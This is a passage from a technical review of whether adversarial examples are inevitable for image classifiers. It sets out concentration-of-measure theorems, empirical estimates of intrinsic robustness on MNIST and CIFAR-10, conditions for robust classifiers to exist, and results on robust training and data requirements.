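For any given label, the latent vectors whose images receive some other label have, by assumption, a total probability of at least one half. By an isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian distributions, expanding a set of probability $\Phi(a)$ by a distance $t$ gives a set of probability at least $\Phi(a+t)$. Expanding the set of vectors with other labels by $\eta/L$ therefore takes in most of the vectors with the given label. Each vector taken in is within $\eta/L$ of a vector with another label, so its image is within $\eta$ of an image with another label. Adding up the probabilities over all labels gives a slightly stronger bound, which implies the one above.

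With $\eta = 2L$, the right-hand side is $1 - 1.253 \times 0.135$, or 0.83, so more than 80% of images are within $2L$ of one that receives a different answer. The size of that change relative to the image depends on $d$. If the generator is scaled so that images are as long on average as their latent vectors, the average length is at least $\sqrt{d-1}$. When $L$ is 1, a change of $2L$ is about 20% of that length for $d = 100$ and 2% for $d = 10{,}000$.

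The bound gets smaller as the number of classes grows. With two equally common classes, the general formula implies that at least half of the images are within $0.67L$ of a different answer. The distance falls to $0.36L$ for ten classes and $0.20L$ for a thousand. The bound is exact when the boundary between two classes is flat in latent space and the generator stretches all distances equally. A classifier that divides latent space into many separate patches, like a checkerboard, is less robust.

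A second theorem in the paper concerns attacks that work on two models at once. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share $\delta$ of the images, and each label covers at most $\tfrac{1}{2} - \delta$ of them, then a single change no larger than $\eta$ alters both models' answers with a probability of at least

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)} - 2\delta.$$

For two models that disagree on 2% of images, this is still 0.79 at $\eta = 2L$. Accurate models must agree on most images, so this suggests why a change designed for one network often fools another. However, the two models may switch to different labels, and although the theorem proves that such a change exists, an attack on one model may not find it.

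On real data, these limits are far above the robustness that networks achieve. For photographs of house numbers, the paper estimates that a change of at most 36% of an average image's length is enough to alter the answer for at least a quarter of the images. For its most accurate network, the actual in-distribution distance was 3.1%. The theorem would allow a classifier more than ten times as robust, so it can't be the main reason this one is vulnerable. A change of about a third of an image's length would also be hard to call imperceptible.

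Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, did without a generator. They treated images as points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Let $U_c$ be the highest density that a class $c$ reaches anywhere, relative to an even spread over the whole cube. If the classifier gives label $c$ to no more than half of the cube, a random member of the class is either misclassified or within an $\ell_2$ distance $\epsilon$ of a point with another label, with a probability of at least

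$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

If ten classes each fill a tenth of the cube evenly, each has a $U_c$ of 10, and the bound at $\epsilon = 1$ is 99.7%, whatever the number of pixels. In an image with 3,072 values, a change of length 1, spread evenly, shifts each value by less than five of the 255 brightness steps.

This result depends heavily on $U_c$. If the members of a class use only half of the range of each value, $U_c$ is at least $2^{3072}$, and the bound guarantees nothing until $\epsilon$ reaches about 18, a third of the longest distance in the cube. Shafahi and colleagues call such tightly packed data "concentrated" and point out that it can be relatively safe. This meaning is almost the opposite of concentration of measure, which makes data vulnerable.

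The choice of norm also matters. For the ten evenly spread classes and the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. A sharper version in the paper guarantees only about 13%. Shafahi and colleagues describe sets that come close to the $\ell_\infty$ limit, so the weakness does not come only from the proof.

They also argue that a large number of pixels is not itself the cause. Replacing every pixel of a handwritten digit with a $2 \times 2$ block of identical pixels quadruples the dimension and doubles every $\ell_2$ distance, including the length of the image and the smallest change that must fool every classifier. The limit on robustness therefore stays the same relative to the image's length. Ordinary networks nevertheless became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, while the change needed to fool adversarially trained networks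 grew in proportion to the image's length. The ordinary networks' increased vulnerability must therefore come from their training and not from a limit that applies to every classifier.

Shafahi and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable than networks for enlarged digits with about the same number of pixels. They attribute this partly to the greater variety of the photographs. That is plausible, but because the experiment measured trained networks, the gap could also reflect how well each had learned its task.

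The same kind of geometry can apply to a network's weights instead of its data. In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, Daniely (2025) proved that for any given input, an untrained convolutional network with random weights very probably gives an output of the opposite sign on some nearby input. Rotating the input has the same effect as drawing new random weights, and for the simplest of these networks the output is positive for half of the rotations and negative for the rest. An untrained network has learned no task, so these sign changes are not errors in any useful sense.

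### What a perfect classifier escapes

The two groups of theorems define a successful attack differently. In the first group, an attack succeeds if it produces an error. These theorems don't apply when the classifier makes no errors, because they rely on expanding the set of errors, which is then empty. In the second group, an attack only has to change the classifier's answer, and the theorems hold for every way of labelling the inputs, including the true one.

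| Result | Data | What lies near most inputs | Is it in-distribution? | Does a perfect classifier escape? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Even spread over a sphere | An error | Yes | Yes |
| Diochnos and colleagues | Random bits | An error | Yes | Yes |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated distribution | An error | Yes | Yes |
| *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* | Images from a smooth generator | A different answer | Yes | No |
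| Shafahi and colleagues | Classes spread over a sphere or cube | An answer that differs from the input's true label | Not necessarily | No |

A perfect classifier for the spheres can also be robust to changes that move a point off them. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, point to the rule that assigns a point to the inner sphere if its distance from the centre is at most 1.15 and to the outer sphere otherwise. No change shorter than 0.15, in any direction, makes this rule misclassify a point from either sphere.

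Głuch and Urbanke also show how to make an accurate but fragile classifier more robust. They divide the space at random into small cells and give each cell the label that the original classifier most often assigns to the data in it. If the original is wrong on a share $\delta$ of inputs, the share on which the new classifier fails under changes of size $\epsilon$ is at most about $2\delta$ plus a term proportional to $\epsilon n$. This guarantee is useful only when $\epsilon$ is well below $1/n$. The errors in the sphere theorem lie at much larger distances, of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the two results are compatible.

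These theorems all leave open the possibility that some defence works. The results about errors show only that, on a concentrated distribution, a defence whose error rate stays above the level set by $\alpha(b)$ cannot move its errors farther than $b$ from most inputs. A defence can still make fewer errors, and the quadratic network shows that the number can reach zero with enough data and a suitable design.

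The results about changed answers also apply to the true labelling, where they mean that most images lie close to an image that truly belongs to another class. No defence can then have high robust accuracy at a perturbation budget that covers this distance, but only because the budget is large enough to change the true label.

If such small changes never alter the true label, then one of the premises must be false. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* concludes that if human vision withstands small changes, a smooth generator with very many latent numbers can't be a correct description of natural images. The two spheres are a simple example of data that break this premise, because no continuous generator can produce both spheres without also producing points in the gap between them.

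Shafahi and colleagues call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", since the limit on robustness depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance. Letting the model answer "don't know" can avoid this limit, because the labelled regions can then be small and far apart, though an attacker could still push inputs into the region where the model declines to answer. No classifier of photographs is known to have an empty error set, so the second premise, that some errors exist, is hard to dispute in practice. The case against defences that leave the error rate unchanged therefore depends on whether photographs are concentrated enough to put most of them within an imperceptible distance of an error.

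## Whether natural images meet the conditions of the impossibility theorems

The geometric argument applies to photographs only if, for every set of images with a noticeable probability, say 5%, almost all other images lie within an imperceptible distance of some image in the set. Nobody can confirm this directly, because the distribution of photographs is unknown and has far too many subsets to check. Refuting it is easier, because it takes only one set that has 5% of the probability but is far from most other images. A classifier could in principle make all its errors in that set, and geometry alone would not force it to be fragile.

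### Estimating concentration from samples

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this idea into a measurement. For an error rate $\rho$ and a budget $\epsilon$, they want to know

$$h(\rho, \epsilon) = \inf\{\mu(E_\epsilon) : \mu(E) \ge \rho\},$$

which is the smallest probability that a set can have after expanding by $\epsilon$, if it had a probability of at least $\rho$ to begin with. Under the error-region definition, every classifier with an error rate of at least $\rho$ has an adversarial risk of at least $h(\rho, \epsilon)$. Its robustness therefore can't exceed $1 - h(\rho, \epsilon)$, a limit that Mahloujifar and colleagues call intrinsic robustness.

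They replaced the unknown distribution with a sample of images and searched only among error regions with simple shapes. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the error region was everything outside a collection of boxes. Their program picked out the images with the closest neighbours, grouped them into clusters and drew a box around each cluster. Keeping the error region away from dense clusters matters because a region that touched one would take in much of it when expanded.

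The shapes have to be simple for the result to hold on new images. With too many boxes, the region fitted quirks of the training images, and regions defined by a neural network did even worse. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that their estimate approaches the true $h$ as the numbers of boxes and samples grow together. But any finite search may miss the best region, so the true $h$ could be lower than the estimate, which would make the attainable robustness higher.

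For CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region that contained 5.94% of test images before expanding and 18.13% afterwards. They then compared a larger region, which grew only from 14.22% to 29.21%, with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which was wrong on 12.70% of unaltered images and 52.96% of attacked ones. The gap was much smaller on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, where the network was wrong on 10.70% of attacked digits and the region expanded to 8.28%. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that the MNIST network was close to the limit.

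### A better shape for the error region

That conclusion about MNIST did not survive a better search. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with a half-space, the set of all images on one side of a flat boundary:

$$\{x : w \cdot x + b \le 0\}.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ distance from an image outside this set to its boundary is $(w \cdot x + b)/\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Expanding the set only moves the boundary, so the probability of the expanded set is easy to estimate.

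Suppose $w$ weights every pixel value equally, so that the half-space contains the darkest 5% of pictures. Changing each value by up to 8 brightness steps changes a picture's average by at most 8, so the expansion adds only pictures whose average brightness is within 8 steps of the cut-off. If average brightness followed a normal curve with a standard deviation of 30 steps, the set would grow from 5% to about 8.4%.

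If the pixels were independent, with a standard deviation of 60 steps for each of the 3,072 values, their average would have a standard deviation of only 1.1 steps, and the same expansion would include practically every picture. Independent coordinates produce concentration because their variations cancel out. In photographs, large areas get brighter or darker together, so much less cancels.

Prescott and colleagues looked for directions in which the images vary a lot compared with $\|w\|_1$. They started from the principal components, the directions of greatest variation in the data, and adjusted the weights by raising them to various powers. They checked the method on Gaussian data, for which the exact answer is known. It found a set containing half of the data that expanded to cover 84.18%, close to the true minimum of 84.13%. Every set found by the method using boxes expanded to cover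 all of the data.

The table gives the share of held-out images inside the expanded region. The regions had to contain at least 1% of images for MNIST and 5% for the other datasets. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | $\ell_\infty$ budget | After expansion, boxes | After expansion, half-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 3.64% | 1.35% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 7.24% | 1.75% |
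| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 8.13% | 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 18.13% | 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 28.83% | 7.34% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 17.46% | 8.01% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 10.17% | 5.56% |

A classifier could therefore be wrong on 5% of CIFAR-10 images and still have no error within 8/255 of nearly 94% of them. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's catalogue had a similar error rate, 6.4%, but AutoAttack raised it to nearly 25%. Sampling error can't account for the gap between this 25% and the roughly 6% that is possible, because Prescott and colleagues measured the expansion on images not used in their search, and the CIFAR-10 figure varied by only about 0.1 percentage points between random splits of the data.

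These figures come from an artificial classifier that gives the correct label everywhere outside the half-space and a wrong one everywhere inside it. Building it requires knowing every correct label in advance, and Prescott and colleagues acknowledge that no learning method may be able to find such a classifier. There is also no reason to expect a trained network's errors to all fall on one side of a flat boundary. The estimates put an upper limit on the vulnerability that concentration forces on a classifier, but they don't predict how vulnerable a trained one will be.

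### Limits for generated images

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* proves that if no label covers more than half of the generated images, most of them lie within $2L$ of an image the classifier labels differently. Here $L$ is the generator's Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how much it stretches distances. Whether a change of $2L$ is small compared with an image depends on how many latent dimensions the generator uses.

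If $L$ is 1 and images are about as long as their latent vectors, a typical image with 10,000 latent numbers has a length of about 100, and the change, of length about 2, is 2% of that. With 20 latent numbers, the typical length is about $\sqrt{20}$, or 4.5, and the same change is about 45% of it, which would be obvious. The number of pixels doesn't affect this calculation. The theorem threatens robustness to small changes only if photographs need a great many latent numbers.

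The theorem also assumes one smooth generator for all the classes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, removed this assumption by giving each class $i$ its own generator $g_i$, so that the classes can be completely separate. They define the in-distribution adversarial risk as

$$\Pr_{(x,i)}\left[\exists z' : \|g_i(z') - x\| \le \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; f(g_i(z')) \neq c(g_i(z'))\right].$$

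This is the probability that a random image has, within the budget, an error that the generator for the image's own class could have produced. It is an error-region definition, and $c$ again gives the true label.

Let $p_i$ be the probability of class $i$, $\rho_i$ the classifier's error rate on that class, and $L_i$ the generator's Lipschitz constant. The constant needs to hold only near most latent vectors, with exceptions of probability $\delta$. Expanding the set of errors within each class's latent space, by the same inequality for Gaussian distributions as before, shows that the in-distribution risk is at least

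$$\sum_i p_i\, \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\rho_i) + \frac{\epsilon}{L_i}\right) - \delta.$$

If the classifier is wrong on 5% of every class and $\epsilon$ equals each $L_i$, the sum is $\Phi(-1.64 + 1)$, so about 26% of images would have an in-distribution error within the budget. If $\epsilon$ is only a tenth of each $L_i$, the figure is about 6%, barely above the 5% error rate.

Zhang and colleagues estimated the constants for two trained generators, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs in ten ImageNet categories. They found values between 7.8 and 14.9. A single generator for all the digits had a constant of about 27, and with that value the theorem in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* gave no useful limit for $\ell_2$ budgets up to 3.

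They then trained networks on images from the separate generators and attacked them without requiring the altered images to stay in-distribution. On the photographs, the best network classified 83.4% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 49.1% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 2 and 27.8% at a budget of 3, while the theorem's upper limits were 81.8% and 80.0%. On the digits, the best accuracy at a budget of 3 was 58.9%, compared with a limit of 97.2%.

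Two simplifications make these limits too strict, so the real gap may be wider. Zhang and colleagues estimated each Lipschitz constant from random movements in latent space, which tend to miss the direction that changes the image most, so the true constants are probably larger, which would raise the limits. The published limits also correspond to a classifier that makes errors at the same minimum rate in every class. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a given overall error rate, the limit is highest when all the errors fall in a single class.

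When Zhang and colleagues restricted the attack to images from the generator, the networks were much more robust and came closer to the theoretical limit, especially on the photographs. This attack adjusts the latent vector to fool the network while keeping its image close to the original. The search is difficult because there is no simple way to project a latent vector back to one whose image is within the budget. A weak search would make the networks look more robust than they are, so it is uncertain how far they remain from the limit.

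In principle, the best attainable robustness is the same against in-distribution and unrestricted attacks, as long as the classes are farther apart than the perturbation budget. Correcting a classifier's answers on all images that the generators can't produce would leave its error rate and its in-distribution errors unchanged but remove every other error. An unrestricted attacker could then do no better than one confined to the distribution. Trained networks are far from this ideal, because such a correction would remove most of the errors that attackers find.

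### When a robust classifier exists

The estimates so far concern classifiers that make some errors. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, also give one necessary condition and one sufficient condition on the data for any robust classifier to exist. They scale the inputs to fit inside a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions and use $\ell_2$ distances.

The necessary condition is that at least one class puts most of its probability on a set of very small volume. In symbols, there is a set $S$ such that

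$$q(S) \ge 1 - \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Vol}(S) \le C e^{-n\epsilon},$$

where $q$ is the distribution of the class and $C$ is the volume of the region in which the classifier gives that class's label. If a classifier fails on at most a share $\delta$ of inputs under changes of size $\epsilon$, some class must meet this condition. If all $K$ classes are equally common, every class must meet it with $K\delta$ in place of $\delta$, and with $C$ as the volume of the largest region.

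The proof has three steps:

1. A classifier that fails on at most a share $\delta$ of all inputs must fail on at most that share of some class. Let $A$ be the region that it assigns to this class.
2. An input from the class is safe only if the whole ball of radius $\epsilon$ around it lies inside $A$. The safe inputs therefore lie in a smaller set $A^{-\epsilon}$, which is $A$ with a layer of thickness $\epsilon$ removed.
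3. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which limits how little a set's volume can grow when the set expands, $\mathrm{Vol}(A^{-\epsilon}) \le (1-\epsilon)^n\, \mathrm{Vol}(A)$. This is at most $e^{-n\epsilon}\, \mathrm{Vol}(A)$.

Removing an outer layer of thickness 0.1 from a ball of radius 1 leaves 73% of its volume in three dimensions, but only about $10^{-141}$ of it in 3,072 dimensions. Nearly all of a high-dimensional region's volume is close to its edge, so a class's images can be safe only if they avoid nearly all of the region that the classifier assigns to that class.

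Besides small volume, Pal and colleagues require the classes to be separated, because otherwise they could all share the same small set. Each class $k$ must have a set $S_k$ that contains all but a share $\delta$ of its probability, and at most a share $\gamma$ of the class may lie within $2\epsilon$ of the other classes' sets. Some classifier then fails on at most $\delta + \gamma$ of inputs under changes of size $\epsilon$.

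The construction gives label $k$ to every point that is within $\epsilon$ of $S_k$ but not within $\epsilon$ of any other class's set. If an input in $S_k$ is more than $2\epsilon$ from all the other sets, a change of at most $\epsilon$ keeps it within $\epsilon$ of $S_k$ and more than $\epsilon$ from the others, so its label stays the same. The distance has to be $2\epsilon$ because an attacker can change inputs from either class. If a cat picture and a dog picture were $1.5\epsilon$ apart, an attacker could turn either one into the picture halfway between them, to which the classifier can give only one label.

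The construction of the robust classifier uses only the separation of the sets, not their volume. The small volume then follows from the necessary condition.

Pal and colleagues also give an example that avoids the limits on robustness proved by Shafahi and colleagues. One class occupies a small cap around the pole of a sphere, with its members' distances from the pole spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. In high dimensions, the density of the first class grows without limit towards the pole, so the theorem doesn't guarantee adversarial examples for that class. A flat cut along the edge of the cap separates the classes. A change of 0.01 can move only a tenth of the first class across the cut and, in 100 dimensions, almost none of the second.

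### Small volume and concentration of measure

Pal and colleagues call a class "concentrated" if most of its probability lies on a set of small volume. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, call such a class "localised" instead. This avoids confusion with concentration of measure, which concerns how quickly a set takes in the rest of the distribution as it expands.

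A class can be localised and also have strong concentration of measure. The two spheres studied by Gilmer and colleagues have zero volume in 500-dimensional space, so each class is as localised as possible, yet the measure on each sphere is strongly concentrated. A robust classifier can exist because the spheres are localised and separated, but concentration makes every classifier with a noticeable error rate fragile.

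For photographs, the evidence on concentration comes from the expanding regions described above. Pal and colleagues argue that people resist small changes to images, so a robust classifier exists and the classes must be localised. This inference is only as strong as the evidence that people are robust, and nobody has tested people with attacks computed from their own brains.

### How far apart the classes are

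Pal and colleagues argue that separation is a mild requirement, since a small change to a picture of a dog is unlikely to turn it into a picture of a cat. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* reports that CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are at least 0.212 apart, which fits this view. Safety at a budget of 8/255 requires a gap of more than twice that budget, or 0.063, so the gap between the training images is more than three times the required minimum. A rule that copied the label of the nearest training image would give the same answer after any change smaller than 0.106 to one of these images.

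This result covers only the images in the collection. Any finite set of points has zero volume and is therefore localised, whatever distribution it came from, and a larger sample would contain closer pairs. Pal and colleagues made a related calculation for the CIFAR-10 test images and note that it is valid only for them. The rule that copies the nearest label might also be wrong on many new photographs, even if its answers are stable on the old ones. Measuring separation for the distribution itself would require knowing which photographs it can produce, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues regard as generally intractable.

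### More pixels

CIFAR-10 and MNIST images are tiny, and concentration might become a problem only at higher resolutions. To test the effect of resolution, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large images to several sizes, keeping the content the same. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and images from ten image generators, where the task was to identify the generator.

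They measured localisation by fitting a box around the images of each class, with its sides along the principal components. From its volume they calculated

$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln \mathrm{Vol}(\text{box})}{n},$$

which makes $e^{-\lambda}$ the typical length of a side, in the sense of a geometric mean. For the seeds, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, so a typical side shrank from 0.45 to about 0.05. The other two collections showed the same trend.

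The trend is plausible, because neighbouring pixels become more alike at higher resolutions, so the images hardly vary in many directions. The box around all the seed images shrank almost as fast as the boxes around single classes, which fits this explanation. But the exact figures are less reliable. The method needs more images than dimensions, so the researchers expanded the 300 images in each seed class to 30,000 by flipping, rotating, cropping and compressing them. At 96 by 96 pixels, each image has 27,648 values, only slightly fewer than the number of images, so the fitted box is likely to be too thin in some directions.

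Even much weaker localisation would raise a class's peak density so far that the limit of Shafahi and colleagues would guarantee nothing at the budgets attackers use. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also correct the theorem's formula from the published $e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}$ to $e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}$, which is what the original proof supports. With ten classes each filling a tenth of the cube, this correction lowers the guarantee at a distance of 1 from 99.7% to 93%.

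Localisation did not make the trained networks more robust. The researchers trained 192 networks, using four designs, four resolutions from 64 to 400 pixels square, and four kinds of training or defence for each collection. For every network, they recorded the size of the change needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The mean squared change per pixel value generally fell as resolution rose, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Typical values ranged from $10^{-4}$, or about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps, to $10^{-6}$, or about a quarter of a step. Forcing the network to give a particular wrong label required only slightly larger changes, and the difference also shrank at higher resolutions.

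These findings differ from those of Shafahi and colleagues, who enlarged digits by repeating pixels. In their experiment, the change needed to fool adversarially trained networks grew as fast as the length of the image. Real photographs gain detail at higher resolutions, unlike the enlarged digits, so the network has a harder learning problem. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the growing vulnerability comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

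### Existence without a method

The measurements show that geometry alone doesn't make adversarial examples inevitable for imperfect classifiers of MNIST and CIFAR-10 at the usual limits on pixel changes. For large photographs, they show that a theorem based on evenly spread classes doesn't apply, but nobody has measured concentration as carefully at those resolutions. None of the results guarantees that training can produce a robust classifier.

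Pal and colleagues stress that their theorem is limited because the set of all convincing dog pictures may be so complicated that it is computationally hard to find a rule that separates them from cat pictures. A network can learn an approximate rule that works well enough on ordinary test images but still makes errors on images close to most of them.

They construct a robust classifier for one special case, in which each class lies near its own low-dimensional flat subspace. The classifier rebuilds an input from a few training images and takes a majority vote of their labels. It also identifies a region around each input in which the vote provably can't change. On MNIST, it classified about 97% of unaltered digits correctly, but an attack that only observed its answers could still find changes outside the guaranteed region that fooled it.

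CIFAR-10 pictures fit this description less readily, so Pal and colleagues first converted them into the internal features of another network. The guarantee then covers changes to the features but not changes to the pixels. An attacker might be able to change the features greatly by altering a few pixels, which Pal and colleagues did not test.

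## How far robust training and more data go

Even if a robust classifier exists, training has to find it from a limited number of examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images until it resisted the attack on nearly all of them. Much of that robustness did not carry over to new images, on which its accuracy was about 87% without an attack but only 47% under attack.

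### Why robustness takes more examples

Schmidt and colleagues explain this gap with a model simple enough to calculate. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, and its class $y$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The two classes are clouds of points around the centres $\theta$ and $-\theta$:

$$x = y\theta + \sigma g,$$

where $g$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. The entries of $\theta$ are themselves draws from a standard normal distribution, so its length is about $\sqrt{d}$. The learner doesn't know $\theta$ and has to estimate it from $n$ labelled examples.

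A natural method is to flip the sign of the examples from class $-1$ and average them all. The average is $\theta$ plus noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ in each coordinate. Let $\hat{w}$ be this average, scaled to length 1. The classifier gives a new input the label $+1$ if $\hat{w} \cdot x$ is positive and $-1$ otherwise. The quantity $y\,\hat{w} \cdot x$ is then positive for a correct answer. It has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a mean of about $\sqrt{d}/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}$, so the ordinary error rate is roughly

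$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}}\right).$$

With a single example and fairly strong noise, the number inside the brackets is about $-\sqrt{d}/\sigma^2$, so one example is enough for good ordinary accuracy if $\sigma^2$ is a few times smaller than $\sqrt{d}$.

Now let an attacker change every number by up to $\epsilon$. The most damaging choice moves each coordinate against the sign of the matching entry of $\hat{w}$, which lowers the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute entries. That sum is about $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sqrt{d}$, or $0.8\sqrt{d}$, so the error rate under attack is roughly

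$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sigma}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}} - \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\epsilon\right]\right).$$

The classifier is right more than half the time only if the term in square brackets is positive. For small $\epsilon$, this requires $n$ to exceed about $0.64\,\epsilon^2\sigma^2$. Since $\sigma^2$ can be of the order of $\sqrt{d}$ while one example still gives good ordinary accuracy, the number of examples needed for robustness can grow as $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

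Take a million numbers per input, about as many as in a colour photograph 577 pixels square, with $\sigma = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$. The attacker can then change each number by only a fortieth of its ordinary noise. The formulas give:

| Training examples | Ordinary error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | Almost 100% |
| 5 | About 1 in 70 million | Almost 100% |
| 50 | About $10^{-62}$ | 99.9% |
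| 100 | About $10^{-110}$ | 0.8% |

A classifier that used the true $\theta$ would make almost no errors even under attack, so the failure with 50 examples comes from too little data, although no ordinary test could reveal it.

Other learning methods might need fewer examples than averaging, but Schmidt and colleagues proved that every method needs at least on the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples in the noisy case. Their attacker computes the best estimate of $\theta$ that the training examples allow, subtracts it from inputs of class $+1$ and adds it to inputs of class $-1$. The two classes then can't be told apart using only the training examples, so any rule learned from them is wrong half the time. The attack is within the budget if no entry of the estimate exceeds $\epsilon$. In the example above, this is over 99% likely with three training examples, so every method has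 an average error of at least 49% under attack. The best method would need between four and a hundred examples, but the theorem doesn't determine where in that range.

Photographs don't follow the two-Gaussian model, and Schmidt and colleagues note that knowledge about the data can substitute for examples. In their second model, every entry of an input is exactly $-1$ or $+1$. Rounding each altered entry to the nearer of these values undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example can be enough for both ordinary and robust accuracy. MNIST's handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and a similar thresholding step greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness. On CIFAR-10 it made no significant difference. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

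### Errors that random examples rarely reach

Unlike other adversarial errors, in-distribution errors count towards ordinary test error, so anything that lowers test error makes them rarer. In principle, more data should therefore help against them.

In the Gaussian example, a typical input has a length of about 20,000, and the classifier trained on one example has an error at an $\ell_2$ distance of about 50 from it. That distance is only 2.5 standard deviations of the noise in one direction, so 0.6% of inputs drawn from the data source are misclassified without any adversary. With five training examples, the distance rises to about 111 and the errors become extremely rare.

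Past that point, random examples rarely include one that the classifier gets wrong. If a classifier errs once in 70 million inputs, a training set of 50,000 new examples has less than one chance in a thousand of containing such an input. The averaging rule still improves, because every example refines its estimate of $\theta$ wherever it falls. Neural networks aren't guaranteed to improve this way, and the toy networks studied by Madan and colleagues needed almost 100 times as much data when the inputs grew from 20 numbers to 100.

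Searching for the errors and training on them should be more efficient than waiting for them to turn up, but the results so far are mixed. Stutz and colleagues lowered test error this way when they knew the exact manifold. In Madan and colleagues' toy task, adding 20,000 errors to the training set did not help.

### Training on pixel changes and on manifold changes

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, compared the two kinds of adversarial training on detailed images with a known manifold. They trained StyleGAN, an image generator, on photographs from ten broad ImageNet categories, then replaced each photograph with a close match that the generator could produce. This gave 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images, all exactly on the generator's manifold.

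One network was trained on pixel attacks with a budget of 4/255, another on changes of up to 0.02 in the generator's latent variables, and a third on both. The last column of the table gives accuracy under an artificial-fog attack that none of the networks was trained on.

| Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack | Fog attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% | 0.03% |
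| On pixel attacks | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% | 19.76% |
| On latent attacks | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% | 22.39% |
| On both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% | 31.78% |

Each kind of training protected mainly against its own kind of attack. Latent training gave almost no protection against pixel attacks because it used only images on the manifold, so it did not directly constrain the network's outputs for images off it. Pixel training covered every direction, but only for small changes, whereas a latent attack can change many pixels by more than 4/255. Training on both kept nearly all of the protection against pixel attacks and about three quarters of the protection against latent ones, and it also helped against the fog.

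The combined training also worked on the original photographs, which need not lie on the generator's manifold. On these photographs, the network scored 74.72% without an attack and 34.63% under the pixel attack, compared with 71.08% and 37.32% for the network trained on pixel attacks alone.

Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show the same separation. But their ImageNet accuracies, 74.72% for ordinary training and 78.10% for latent training, exactly match those of Lin and colleagues, so the two papers probably aren't independent evidence that latent training improves ordinary accuracy on photographs.

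Latent attacks still fooled the network trained on them for about 65% of the images it had classified correctly. Some of these failures may not be errors, because Lin and colleagues limited the size of the latent change but didn't check that the image still showed the same kind of object. They also used weaker attacks than AutoAttack, so the true robustness to pixel changes may be lower than the figures in the table.

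### Steering pixel attacks towards the data

A more recent method keeps the usual pixel budget but tries to prevent training from concentrating on changes that lead away from the data. Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, designed it for datasets in which some classes have very few examples. Their attack solves

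$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left[L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \lambda\, \mathrm{dist}\big(\phi(x+\delta), M_y\big)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ is again the network's parameters, $\phi$ is its internal features, and $M_y$ is an estimate of where the features of class $y$ normally lie. The second term penalises the squared distance from that estimate, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The method also trains the network's final layer to keep all the classes at similar angles from one another.

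In the tests, the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest. On this version of CIFAR-10, the full method's accuracy under AutoAttack was 55.1%, compared with 45.2% for standard adversarial training and 52.6% for the best earlier method in the comparison. On CIFAR-100, the manifold penalty alone raised accuracy from a baseline of 25.9% to 27.6%, the angle adjustment alone raised it to 28.6%, and the full method raised it to 34.6%. For the rare classes, the penalty mattered more, raising accuracy from 12.1% to 15.8% by itself.

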